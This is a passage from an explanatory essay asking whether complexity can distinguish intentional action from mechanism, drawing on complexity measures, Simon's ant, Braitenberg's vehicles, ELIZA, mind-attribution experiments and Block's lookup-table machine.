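# Intentional action and complexity: what distinguishes an agent from a complex mechanism

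## What intentional action is and what complexity measures

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, such as voting by a show of hands, flipping a switch or lying to a colleague. Philosophers of action try to explain how such actions differ from things that merely happen, including things that happen to people. Most of their answers involve features of the mind, such as reasons, desires or plans. Another kind of answer is based on complexity. People and animals are far more complicated than stones, and their behaviour is harder to predict, so perhaps a system acts intentionally once it, or its behaviour, is complex enough. Whether that answer can work depends on what "intentional" and "complex" mean, and both words have several meanings.

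### Acting on purpose

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asked what remains if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Something seems to remain, because a sleeper's arm can go up when somebody tickles them, without the sleeper raising it. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) notes that this question is often credited with prompting modern theories of what action adds to bodily movement.

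Wittgenstein did not say what must be added to a bodily movement to make it an action. He wondered about sensations in the muscles and joints, but imagined a laboratory subject under an electric current who reports, eyes shut, that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm lies still. So the feeling of moving can occur without the movement. His remarks on voluntary movement are mostly negative: people do not wait for their arms to rise, do not usually try to raise them, and are not surprised when they go up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that reading the question as a search for an extra component is common but contested. A number of philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, have argued that adding something to a bare movement cannot make it an action. An account based on complexity treats a quantity as the extra component, so if the critics are right, it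 fails however complexity is measured, as do most of its rivals.

Some cases fall between a bare happening and an intentional action. A fire is active when it burns a passive log, so there is activity even where nothing is alive. Ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle sets apart what human beings do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater.

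The line between an action and an intentional action is harder to see. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, illustrates it with a man who spills his coffee. If he tips out the cup in order to spill the coffee, he spills it intentionally. If he tips it out believing that it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, but not an intentional one. If someone jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, he has not acted at all. Davidson's criterion is that a person is the agent of an event if, under some description of what he did, he did it intentionally. Mistakes such as misreading a sign therefore count as actions, because the person intentionally read the sign, even though nobody can intentionally misread one.

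Davidson's best-known example illustrates the same idea. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The person turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally, although both are the same finger movement.

This is a problem for defining intentional action by complexity. A complexity measure assigns a number to an event, or to a record of it, and here there is only one event. The number is the same whether we call the event "turning on the light" or "alerting the burglar", so we cannot use it to tell which description is the intentional one. The best reply is to ask less of the measure. Davidson points out that whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described, but whether someone is the agent of an event does not. A complexity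 measure might still identify the events that are intentional under at least one description, and from here on we consider only whether it can do that.

Intention also differs from intentionality. An intention is the state of being set on doing something, and a person can intend to see a dentist in March for weeks before acting on it. Intentionality, in the philosophers' sense, is aboutness. A belief that it is raining is about the rain but is not a plan to do anything. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, uses "intentional states" in this second sense, which covers both beliefs and desires, and requires that such states help to generate and guide an intentional agent's behaviour. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, distinguish directedness from directedness toward a goal. A road map is about roads, at least in a derived sense, but it has no goal.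 A person can also act purposefully without having a purpose in mind, as in O'Brien's example of someone who whistles a tune while working.

### Three measures of complexity

Complexity still has no agreed definition, as *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content* reported in August 2026. Three kinds of measure matter most here.

Entropy, in the sense that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average uncertainty about an outcome. If each possible outcome x has probability p(x), then

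H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and the unit is the bit. For a fair coin this gives −(½ × log₂ ½ + ½ × log₂ ½) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess and has about 0.47 bits. A machine that always prints the same fixed sequence has a single possible outcome with probability 1, and because log₂ 1 = 0, its entropy is 0, however long and intricate the sequence. For something that goes on producing symbols, the useful figure is the entropy rate, the entropy per symbol in the long run.

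The fixed sequence has zero entropy, however complex it is, because entropy describes the range of messages a source might produce, not the particular message it did produce. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a source with only two possible messages, which has at most 1 bit of entropy even if each message is an encyclopedia. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a taxonomy of complexity measures, accordingly rates entropy as strong at capturing randomness but limited at capturing complexity.

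The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a single object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. For a string of ten thousand 1s, that program amounts to "print 1, ten thousand times", which takes about 14 bits for the number 10,000 plus a small fixed overhead. For a record of ten thousand fair coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a bound showing that the chance of a program being even twenty bits shorter is below one in a million. The choice of programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant, so it matters little for long strings.

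The digits of π show how much these two measures can differ. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) points out that all digits occur equally often, as do all pairs and all triples, so estimating the entropy from the digits gives the maximum value. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Alice has to transmit ten billion of these digits. Coding them by frequency, whether singly or in groups of three, barely shortens her message, but she could simply send the formula 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) instead.

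Both measures score coin tosses highest, but a page of coin tosses is not complex in the way that a living cell is. The physicist Charles Bennett makes this complaint about description length in a blog post, *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), where he calls such strings "trivial and unorganized". He wants a measure of organised complexity that is low for both perfect order and pure noise. His own proposal, logical depth, is the time that the shortest program for producing an object takes to run. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run. Ten thousand 1s are not deep, because their short program finishes quickly. Ten thousand coin tosses are not deep either, because their program, though long, only copies out the tosses it contains and also finishes quickly.

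James Crutchfield's approach measures memory instead of time. In *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, Feldman and Crutchfield favour excess entropy, the number of bits that one half of an endless sequence carries about the other half. Fair coin tosses score 0 because earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. An endless row of 1s also scores 0 because every symbol is already certain. A sequence that repeats with period P scores log₂ P. The sequence 010101… therefore scores 1 bit, since a predictor has to remember only whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1. A pattern that repeats every 1,729 symbols scores about 10.8 bits.

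The usual test of a complexity measure is whether it is low for both order and noise, but this test is weak. Feldman and Crutchfield took a rival measure that passed, corrected it so that it grew properly with the size of the system, and found that for strings of 0s and 1s it reduced to h(1 − h), where h is the entropy rate. This is 0 for order, 0 for noise and positive in between, but it adds no information beyond entropy. *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content* uses the variance of an outcome's information content, −log₂ p(x), as its measure. This variance picks up structure in models of magnets that entropy misses, but it is also about 0.9 for the nine-in-ten coin, whose tosses are independent and have no pattern. On Feldman and Crutchfield's view, any collection of independent coins should score 0.

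Five sequences of 0s and 1s, each N symbols long with N very large, bring out the disagreement:

| Sequence | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Description length (bits, roughly) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111… | 0 | log₂ N | 0 |
| 0101… | 0 | log₂ N | 1 |
| A patternless block of 1,729 symbols, repeated | 0 | 1,729 + log₂ N | 10.8 |
| Fair coin tosses | 1 | N | 0 |
| π in binary | 1, judged by frequencies | log₂ N | 0, judged by frequencies |

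By entropy, π and the coin are equally complex. By description length, π drops to the level of the row of 1s, and the repeated block moves up to second place. By excess entropy, the repeated block is the most complex and the coin ties for last. Calling one system more complex than another is therefore meaningless unless the measure is specified.

### Complexity of what, and for whom

An agent's behavioural complexity is how hard its outward behaviour is to describe or predict. Its cognitive complexity is how many inner states and levels of processing produce that behaviour, and how richly they connect. A chess player who thinks for forty minutes and then pushes a pawn one square shows very little behavioural complexity but a great deal of cognitive complexity. A coin-tossing machine produces results that are hard to predict, though very little processing goes into them.

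Observed complexity is the complexity an observer sees in a system, and it depends on what the observer knows and can compute. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string. The output of a strong generator looks like pure noise to anyone who lacks the seed and has only a feasible amount of computing time, although the seed is enough to reproduce every digit. This matters for intention because some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett with his "intentional stance", tie intention to the observer's best way of predicting a system.

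Contextual complexity is the complexity of the surroundings that an agent takes in and uses. Pandžić and colleagues, following the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard, hold that intentional action depends on "complex contextual patterns" more than on single stimuli. Take a driver who slows down because the light is amber, the road is wet and the lorry behind is keeping its distance. The decision depends on these facts together, but an onlooker sees only a car slowing down. The pseudorandom generator takes in one number, but its output looks very complicated to an observer. The claim that intention goes with "perceived complexity" could therefore refer to the complexity an agent takes in or the complexity an observer sees, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

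### Two claims about complexity and intention

The sufficiency claim is that, on some stated measure, there is a level of complexity at which any system's behaviour is intentional under at least one description. The necessity claim, which is weaker, is that on some stated measure there is a level, above the bare minimum, below which nothing acts intentionally. Defining intentional action by complexity requires both claims to hold for the same measure and level. If everything that scores above 100 acts intentionally and nothing that scores below 10 does, both claims are true, but neither determines whether a system that scores 50 acts intentionally.

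Few accounts in this field give sufficient conditions for intentional action or agency. Davidson, who held that beliefs and desires cause intentional actions, once hoped to state some but later concluded that he could not. O'Brien's conditions all have the form "if S is an intentional agent, then…", so they can show that a candidate isn't an intentional agent but can't establish that it is. She grants that bees behave in complex ways when they build hives and make honey, but sees grounds for doubting that they are intentional agents. Pandžić and colleagues list five features of intentional action, including complexity, and say that none is sufficient alone.

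The first difficulty for complexity is that some intentional actions are very simple. Raising a finger on purpose is a clear case of intentional action, and Davidson counts such a movement as a primitive action, one that the agent does not bring about by doing something else first. Yet the full record of the movement is "down, then up", which is close to the bottom on every measure above. Behavioural complexity is therefore not necessary for intentional action, unless the required level is so low that a falling stone would also meet it. The example does not refute the claim that cognitive complexity is necessary, because the person raising the finger has a brain.

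A machine that tosses a coin a million times and prints the results is a counterexample to the claim that complexity is sufficient for intentional action. Its output has the highest entropy rate that two symbols allow, and the output's description length will pass any given level if the machine runs long enough, but the machine intends nothing. Adding a person does little to support the claim. Pandžić and colleagues imagine an agent who throws a die to choose among a great many options. The choice is very uncertain, but they do not count that as a sign of intention unless the agent also intends to be surprised.

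Organised complexity, on which coin tosses score zero, can also be high without intentional action. The excess entropy of a repeating sequence is log₂ P, which grows without limit as the period P gets longer, so a mechanical counter with enough wheels will pass any level. Feldman and Crutchfield mention that excess entropy is infinite for the logistic map at the setting where its period has doubled without end. The map only turns each number x into a fixed multiple of x(1 − x), and nobody thinks it does so on purpose.

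## How observers read intention into behaviour

People readily attribute intentions to some very simple systems, partly because their behaviour looks complicated. Yet nobody attributes intentions to a coin-tossing machine, however high its output scores for complexity. How complex a system's behaviour looks depends on its surroundings and the observer as well as on the system itself, so it is poor evidence of what is inside the system.

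### Simon's ant

In "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. It angles to the right to ease its climb up a small, steep dune, goes round a pebble, stops to meet another ant and moves on. Simon imagined showing an unlabelled sketch of the path to a friend, who might take it for the track of an expert skier on a rocky slope or a student's search for a proof in geometry.

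The ant needs very little to produce this path. It has a rough sense of where home is, climbs steep slopes at an angle, and goes round whatever it cannot cross. It cannot see far, so it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concluded that the complexity of the path is in the surface of the beach. Another small creature with its home in the same place might well follow a very similar path, and so might a machine with the same few rules.

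Description length makes this more exact. A program can print the ant's path if it contains a map of the beach and the ant's rules. Writing K for description length,

K(path) ≤ K(beach) + K(rules) + c

where c is a small allowance for the positions of the ant and its home and for the code that joins the parts together. The map might take millions of bits and the rules a few hundred. On a beach without obstacles, the same ant walks straight home, and its path takes very few bits to describe. The figure for the path can therefore rise enormously without any change in the ant. An observer who has the map needs only the rules to work out the path, while the friend with the sketch has to make sense of the whole irregular line.

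Simon then replaced "ant" with "man" and proposed that a human being, viewed as a behaving system, is also quite simple. To protect this claim, he limited it to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counted a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. This second step is a large concession, because memory holds a person's plans and promises, which most theories of intention would put inside the agent. The ant example supports the more modest conclusion that complicated behaviour does not require a complicated mechanism.

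The neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches the same conclusion in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*. He treats behaviour as a joint product of the agent, its environment and the observer, who decides where one piece of behaviour ends and what to call it. His example is Konrad Lorenz's finding that quite different stimuli set off the various things a mother duck does with her ducklings. An onlooker would call these actions parenting and might attribute them all to a single inner state of caring for the young, but they have the duckling in common only from the onlooker's point of view.

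A simple mechanism doesn't rule out intention, however. Seth also mentions research on how cricketers catch a high ball. A fielder can reach the ball before it lands without calculating its whole flight, by running so that the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball changes at a constant rate. The fielder still catches it on purpose. So when we discover a simple rule behind some behaviour, we can no longer use the behaviour's complexity as an argument for intention, but the rule itself is not an argument against intention.

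### Braitenberg's vehicles

Valentino Braitenberg, who studied brain anatomy, went further than Simon and designed simple machines that seem to have feelings. His book *Vehicles* (1984) is a series of thought experiments about small carts. One of the earliest has left and right light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving the wheel on its own side. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, and the cart has no memory or map.

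Suppose the wires do not cross and more light on a sensor makes its motor run faster. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. As it gets further away, both sensors receive less light and both wheels slow down. The cart moves quickly away from bright places and slowly in dark ones, and Braitenberg called it a coward.

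If the wires cross, the left sensor drives the right wheel. The cart then swings left, towards the lamp, speeds up as it receives more light, and hits the lamp as if it wanted to destroy it. Two other carts have wires that inhibit the motors. Their wheels turn by themselves in the dark and slow down in the light.

| Wiring | With a lamp ahead and to the left | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed, exciting | Left wheel speeds up; the cart turns away and slows as the light fades | Fear |
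| Crossed, exciting | Right wheel speeds up; the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates | Aggression |
| Uncrossed, inhibiting | Left wheel slows; the cart turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it | Love |
| Crossed, inhibiting | Right wheel slows; the cart turns away and speeds up as it leaves | Curiosity about other lamps |

The descriptions in the last column are natural, but they can lead to wrong predictions. If the lamp stands exactly in front of the "cowardly" cart, both sensors receive the same light and both wheels speed up equally, so the cart may drive straight into the lamp. Unlike someone who knew the wiring, someone who thought the cart was afraid of light would not expect this.

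Braitenberg then gave a cart four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. This cart can avoid hot places while charging at light bulbs, and he joked that we must now admit it has values and even knowledge. In another cart, a motor speeds up as the stimulation grows but slows down beyond a certain point. That cart may approach a lamp, turn away, circle back and turn away again, and its path is hard to predict without building the cart and running it.

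From these examples Braitenberg drew what he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is fairly easy to invent a mechanism and find out what it does, but much harder to work out the mechanism from the behaviour, partly because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. He added that because analysis is hard, people who analyse a machine from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is. He supported this with his carts rather than with measurements. If he is right, observers' estimates of complexity are biased upwards as well as subject to large error, because observers count their own difficulty in explaining a system as complexity in the system.

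### ELIZA

Observers also read intention into conversation. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that exchanged typed messages with its user. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each message for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the message around it and put some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. If a user typed that the program seemed to hate them, it could pick out the word "hate" and print a question about what made them think so. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

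The variety in ELIZA's conversations came from what its users typed, much as the complexity of the ant's path in Simon's example comes from the beach. Users also supplied the purpose, because a therapist who answers a question with another question seems to have a reason for it. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She knew it was a program, so knowing this is not enough to stop people from responding as if somebody were there. Weizenbaum thought a plain explanation of how such a program works dispels the impression. The explanation does not change the program's output, so any complexity that disappears was only observed complexity.

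### Moving shapes

Anecdotes about carts and therapists don't show which features of behaviour make people see intention. Psychologists have studied this in experiments since 1944, when Heider and Simmel showed a film of about two and a half minutes to three groups of undergraduate women (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*). In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as animate beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

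Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, so the group's agreement about the details is more informative than the fact that they did so. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or in similar terms, and 33 thought the disc entered the rectangle for protection. Half told a story in which two men fight over a woman.

The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film are very simple, but their movements are tedious to describe. Heider and Simmel acknowledged using some "anthropomorphic" words in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand". This suggests one connection between complexity and intention. When movements are hard to describe as movements, a story about what the shapes are trying to do is shorter and easier to remember. That is a reason to tell the story, but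 it is not evidence that the cardboard triangles had aims.

The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. This is a useful test of complexity, although Heider and Simmel did not design it as one. A program that prints the film's frames needs only one extra instruction to print them in reverse, so the two versions have almost the same description length. Entropy doesn't change either, since every frame occurs as often as before. Yet the viewers saw different intentions. In the reversed film, the small triangle hit the large one instead of being hit by it. Viewers of the forward film almost always saw the large triangle chase the other two shapes round the rectangle. Of the nine viewers of the reversed film who described this scene clearly, four saw the pair chase the large triangle and five saw it lead them. All but two of the 44 still described human actions, but this group too had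 been told to do so.

Heider and Simmel argued that viewers see a shape as acting when they place the origin of a movement in it. The large triangle moves first and the small one moves on contact, so the large one seems to have struck the small one. Reversing the film reverses this order. The door moves only when a shape is touching it, so nobody sees it push a triangle, although the two move together. Sometimes the movement alone is not enough, and viewers also rely on everything else they have seen. If a dog runs behind a rabbit, we see a chase, but if a small rabbit runs behind a big one, we see the small one following.

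György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues isolated a different cue in 1995. They repeatedly showed twelve-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle reached a large circle by jumping over a barrier between them. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier and showed them either the same jump or a straight path to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an infant did not expect what it saw. In a control condition, the barrier had never been in the way, so the jump was unnecessary from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump.

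The cue here is efficiency. With the barrier in place, a jump is about the shortest route, but without it, the same curve is a detour. Efficiency therefore depends on how a movement relates to a goal and the surroundings, and it cannot be measured from the curve alone. The curve is also more complex than the straight line, but the infants found it harder to make sense of when there was no barrier to jump over. In 1999 the group reported the same pattern in infants of nine months, but not six, and found that it did not depend on cues such as seeing the circle start to move by itself.

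It is less clear whether the infants attributed an intention. They may have expected only that a moving thing would take the shortest path to its endpoint. Gergely and Csibra themselves later argued that infants can reason about goals and efficient means without any idea of beliefs or desires.

### Unpredictable machines

Efficient behaviour is predictable once an observer knows the goal, but people also see minds in machines they cannot predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, proposed that people attribute human-like mental states to things partly to understand and control them. If so, people should do this more when a thing behaves unpredictably.

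Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to agree that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52. In a second sample of 63, the correlation between malfunctions and apparent beliefs and desires was 0.34. These correlations could have other causes, such as annoyance or lack of expertise, so the next study controlled what people read about each device. Thirty-two participants read about 30 gadgets, such as Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, and that the owner could not choose which. Participants were told to answer literally, and rated how far each gadget had things like a mind of its own, intentions and emotions on a scale from 1 ("not at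 all") to 7. Unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and predictable ones 1.69. The difference is reliable, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale.

In another study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of the robot Asimo. The answers were random but came in fixed proportions, so the ratings can be compared with the entropy of an answer.

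| Asimo's answers | Entropy per answer, from the proportions | Mean rating of mental states (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 1 bit | 1.87 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 0.72 bits | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 0.72 bits | 1.26 |

Ratings were highest where entropy was highest, as the theory predicts. The robot that answered evenly was rated significantly higher than the one that mostly answered no, but not significantly higher than the one that mostly answered yes. The two uneven robots had the same entropy but received somewhat different ratings, although this difference could be due to chance. Waytz and colleagues suggest that the mostly negative answers may have fitted the questions better. Entropy accounts for at most part of the pattern, and even the least predictable robot was rated below 2 out of 5.

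In a brain-scanning study, 23 people rated whether gadgets had minds of their own, averaging 2.73 out of 5 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.58 for predictable ones. A region in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about other people's minds, was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. This suggests that the participants were not just speaking figuratively, although the region also responds to rewards and prediction errors.

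In perhaps the most telling study, sixty-three people watched the same videos of a robot, which stopped before the robot finished what it was doing. Some had to predict what it would do next and earned a dollar for every correct answer. They attributed more of a mind to the robot than those who only watched. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so the difference came from the observers' motive to predict it, not from the robot's complexity or unpredictability.

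### Harmful side effects

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that something outside the behaviour had an even larger effect on whether people judged it intentional. In a 2003 study, he gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

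The chairman says the same thing in both stories, with the same indifference and aim. The stories are equally complex on any reasonable measure and differ only in the moral value of the side effect. Predictability cannot explain the result either, because the chairman knows in both cases what the programme will do.

Philosophers disagree about what this reveals. The ordinary concept of intentional action may be partly moral, in which case people's answers are correct, or the wish to blame the chairman may distort their judgement. Richard Holton accepts the asymmetry but explains it by the chairman's relation to a norm. In his view, someone who knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment breaks it intentionally, but someone who happens to comply with a norm without caring about it does not comply intentionally. None of the three accounts explains the answers by the chairman's observable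 behaviour alone.

### Robots and chatbots

Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues built a questionnaire in 2019 to measure how people explain a humanoid robot's behaviour. It contains 34 short picture stories about iCub, a robot the size of a small child, with a face and hands. Under each story, participants move a slider between a mechanical explanation, which refers to things like sensors and calibration, and a mental one, which refers to things like wanting or believing. The average among just over a hundred participants was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). People leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations, but their answers varied from story to story.

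When people read intention into a robot's behaviour, how human it looks may matter less than what it does. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, gave 664 Americans a short scenario in which a stranger offers a driver a parking space. A picture showed the stranger as a human or as one of five robots, from the barely human-like Jibo to the Geminoid, a close copy of a living person. In half the cases the stranger also offered the driver 10 dollars to park there. Participants explained in their own words why the stranger made the offer, and a coder sorted the explanations. The odd payment made people more likely to explain a robot's offer by what the robot wanted or believed. Participants gave this kind of explanation more often for the human than for any robot, but the study found no difference among the five robots.

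The payment adds only one sentence to the scenario, so complexity hardly changes. But it breaks an expectation, since strangers do not usually pay people to accept a free parking space, and participants looked for a hidden motive. Lebrun and colleagues also had participants rate each stranger's "intentionality", a score that averages how rational, self-reliant, intelligent and intentional the stranger seems. The payment lowered this score from 4.44 to 4.14 out of 7, even though it led people to mention a robot's motives more often. The human also scored lower than Romeo, a mid-range robot. The human surely did not act less intentionally than the robot, so the scale must largely measure whether the stranger seemed sensible.

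Researchers can test how people read intention into behaviour by showing them identical replies and changing only whether these are attributed to a person or a chatbot. In Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, someone says they ate fried chicken all day and is told, "You ate so healthily!" Thirty participants believed that the replies came from a person and 29 that they came from an AI companion. Each later judged 40 ironic dialogues. They took the reply as irony in about 70% of cases when they attributed it to a human and about 55% when they attributed it to an AI. They put it down to misunderstanding in 15% of cases for the human and 39% for the AI. Brain recordings fitted this pattern. A signal that researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning differed between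 ironic and literal remarks by 0.62 microvolts when participants believed the speaker was human and by 0.35 when they believed it was an AI.

This result concerns only ironic intention. Someone who misunderstands a remark about fried chicken and praises the speaker's diet still offers the praise on purpose, just as Davidson's misreader intentionally reads the sign. So participants who chose "misunderstanding" may still have believed that the AI replied intentionally, but thought it too unreliable to be joking. Even so, the wording and its complexity were identical in the two groups, and a belief about the source changed which intention people saw.

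A short video can change how far people attribute mental capacities to language models. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025). Participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings overall than the other groups, and the result held up with 604 people nine months later. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with no video. Participants had not seen the models do anything new, so the difference came from how the video presented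 them.

### Which cue does the work

The reversed film, the chairman's two stories and the relabelled chatbot replies all change people's judgements about intention while keeping complexity the same or nearly so. If complexity were the main cue, those judgements should have stayed roughly the same. Complexity may still have some effect, since none of the experiments varies it while holding everything else fixed.

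Unpredictability makes observers read more intention into behaviour, though the effect is usually small. It seems to work by giving them a problem to solve, which would explain why paying people to predict a robot has a similar effect to making a gadget erratic. Observers are then more likely to settle on a goal as the solution if the behaviour is an efficient way to reach it. The next turn of Simon's ant, for example, is hard to predict from the sketch, but the path has what Simon called "an underlying sense of direction", and anyone who guesses where home is can see why the detours make sense. A coin-tossing machine is at least as unpredictable, but no goal makes one sequence of heads and tails more efficient than another. This may be why unpredictable gadgets get slightly higher ratings than predictable ones but stay near the bottom of the scale.

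Moral value helps determine under which descriptions people call an action intentional, while efficiency and self-propelled movement help them decide whether they are looking at an agent at all. Readers of the chairman story agree that he is an agent who starts the programme on purpose, but they disagree about whether he brought about one of its effects intentionally. Breaking a social expectation, as in the odd parking offer, falls somewhere between these two kinds of cue, since it made people look for motives even in a robot that barely resembles a person.

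All of this concerns when people attribute intention, not when it is present. Heider and Simmel stated that they did not aim to find out whether their viewers' answers were correct. Their triangles were pieces of cardboard that somebody moved by hand between exposures. Any viewer who literally believed that the large triangle was angry was mistaken, however many others agreed. Even a perfect correlation between complexity and attribution would not support the sufficiency claim, that enough complexity makes behaviour intentional.

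A defender of everyday judgement can reply that attributing intentions may still be reliable in familiar cases. People predict one another all their lives and get constant corrections. If I think you are reaching for the salt and you pick up the pepper, I find out at once, and I can also ask you. Most of the things that people have seen move by themselves and take efficient routes round obstacles are animals, and many are other people. It would be odd to abandon a method that works in everyday life because it fails on a film of triangles.

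The reply is sound, but how far it extends depends on how common intention is among the things being judged. Take some invented figures. Suppose that a cue is present in 95% of cases where there is an intention and in 5% of cases where there is none. If 90% of the movements we judge are intentional, as may be roughly true of people at a dinner table, then the probability of an intention, given the cue, is

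(0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

If only 1% of the cases are intentional, the same cue gives

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

An observer who is as confident about a collection of unfamiliar machines as about the people at a dinner table will therefore often be wrong, even if the cue is equally accurate for both. In practice, the cue is likely to be less accurate for machines, because people can design them to produce it. Braitenberg chose his wiring so that the carts would look frightened or angry, and Weizenbaum had his program imitate a therapist because a therapist can say so little. Rao and colleagues note that developers increasingly train language models to use humour and irony to build rapport with users.

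## The lookup-table machine and what behaviour leaves open

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that knowing everything a system does, and everything it would do in other circumstances, would not settle whether it is intelligent. His argument goes beyond cases where observers may misread a simple system only because they see too little of it, such as Heider and Simmel's short film or ELIZA, which a suspicious user could soon expose. Block's example is a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a table.

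Block's view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*). The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), notes that Turing offered the test as a sufficient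 condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, and did not intend to define thinking.

Behaviourists do want a definition, however, and Block builds the best one he can before attacking it. In the crudest version, a system is intelligent if it passes the test. But a machine that types random characters could pass by luck, and an intelligent system could fail for some irrelevant reason. A better version requires a disposition to pass, but this still depends on the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or mistake a program like ELIZA for an intelligent one. Block therefore drops the judges and requires a disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without presupposing intelligence.

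Even this definition excludes too many people. Someone who is paralysed, or who thinks it wise to appear stupid, has no disposition to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to do so. Block's final version therefore defines conversational intelligence as that capacity.

The usual objections to behaviourism do not refute this definition. One objection is that pain behaviour is not sufficient for pain, because perfect actors who feel no pain could want so badly to seem in pain that they behave exactly as if they were. But an actor who could fake intelligence in every possible conversation would have to be intelligent to do it. To refute the definition, Block needed a system that has the capacity without any intelligence.

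### How the machine works

People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, because the keyboard has finitely many characters. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers keeps the strings that read as conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then record these strings on tape.

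When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next message, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. In McDermott's example, the judge remarks that it is sunny, and the machine prints that the forecast was for rain. The judge then admits lying about the sun, and the machine prints a joke about having passed the first part of the test. The joke fits because whoever wrote it did so with the earlier sentences in mind.

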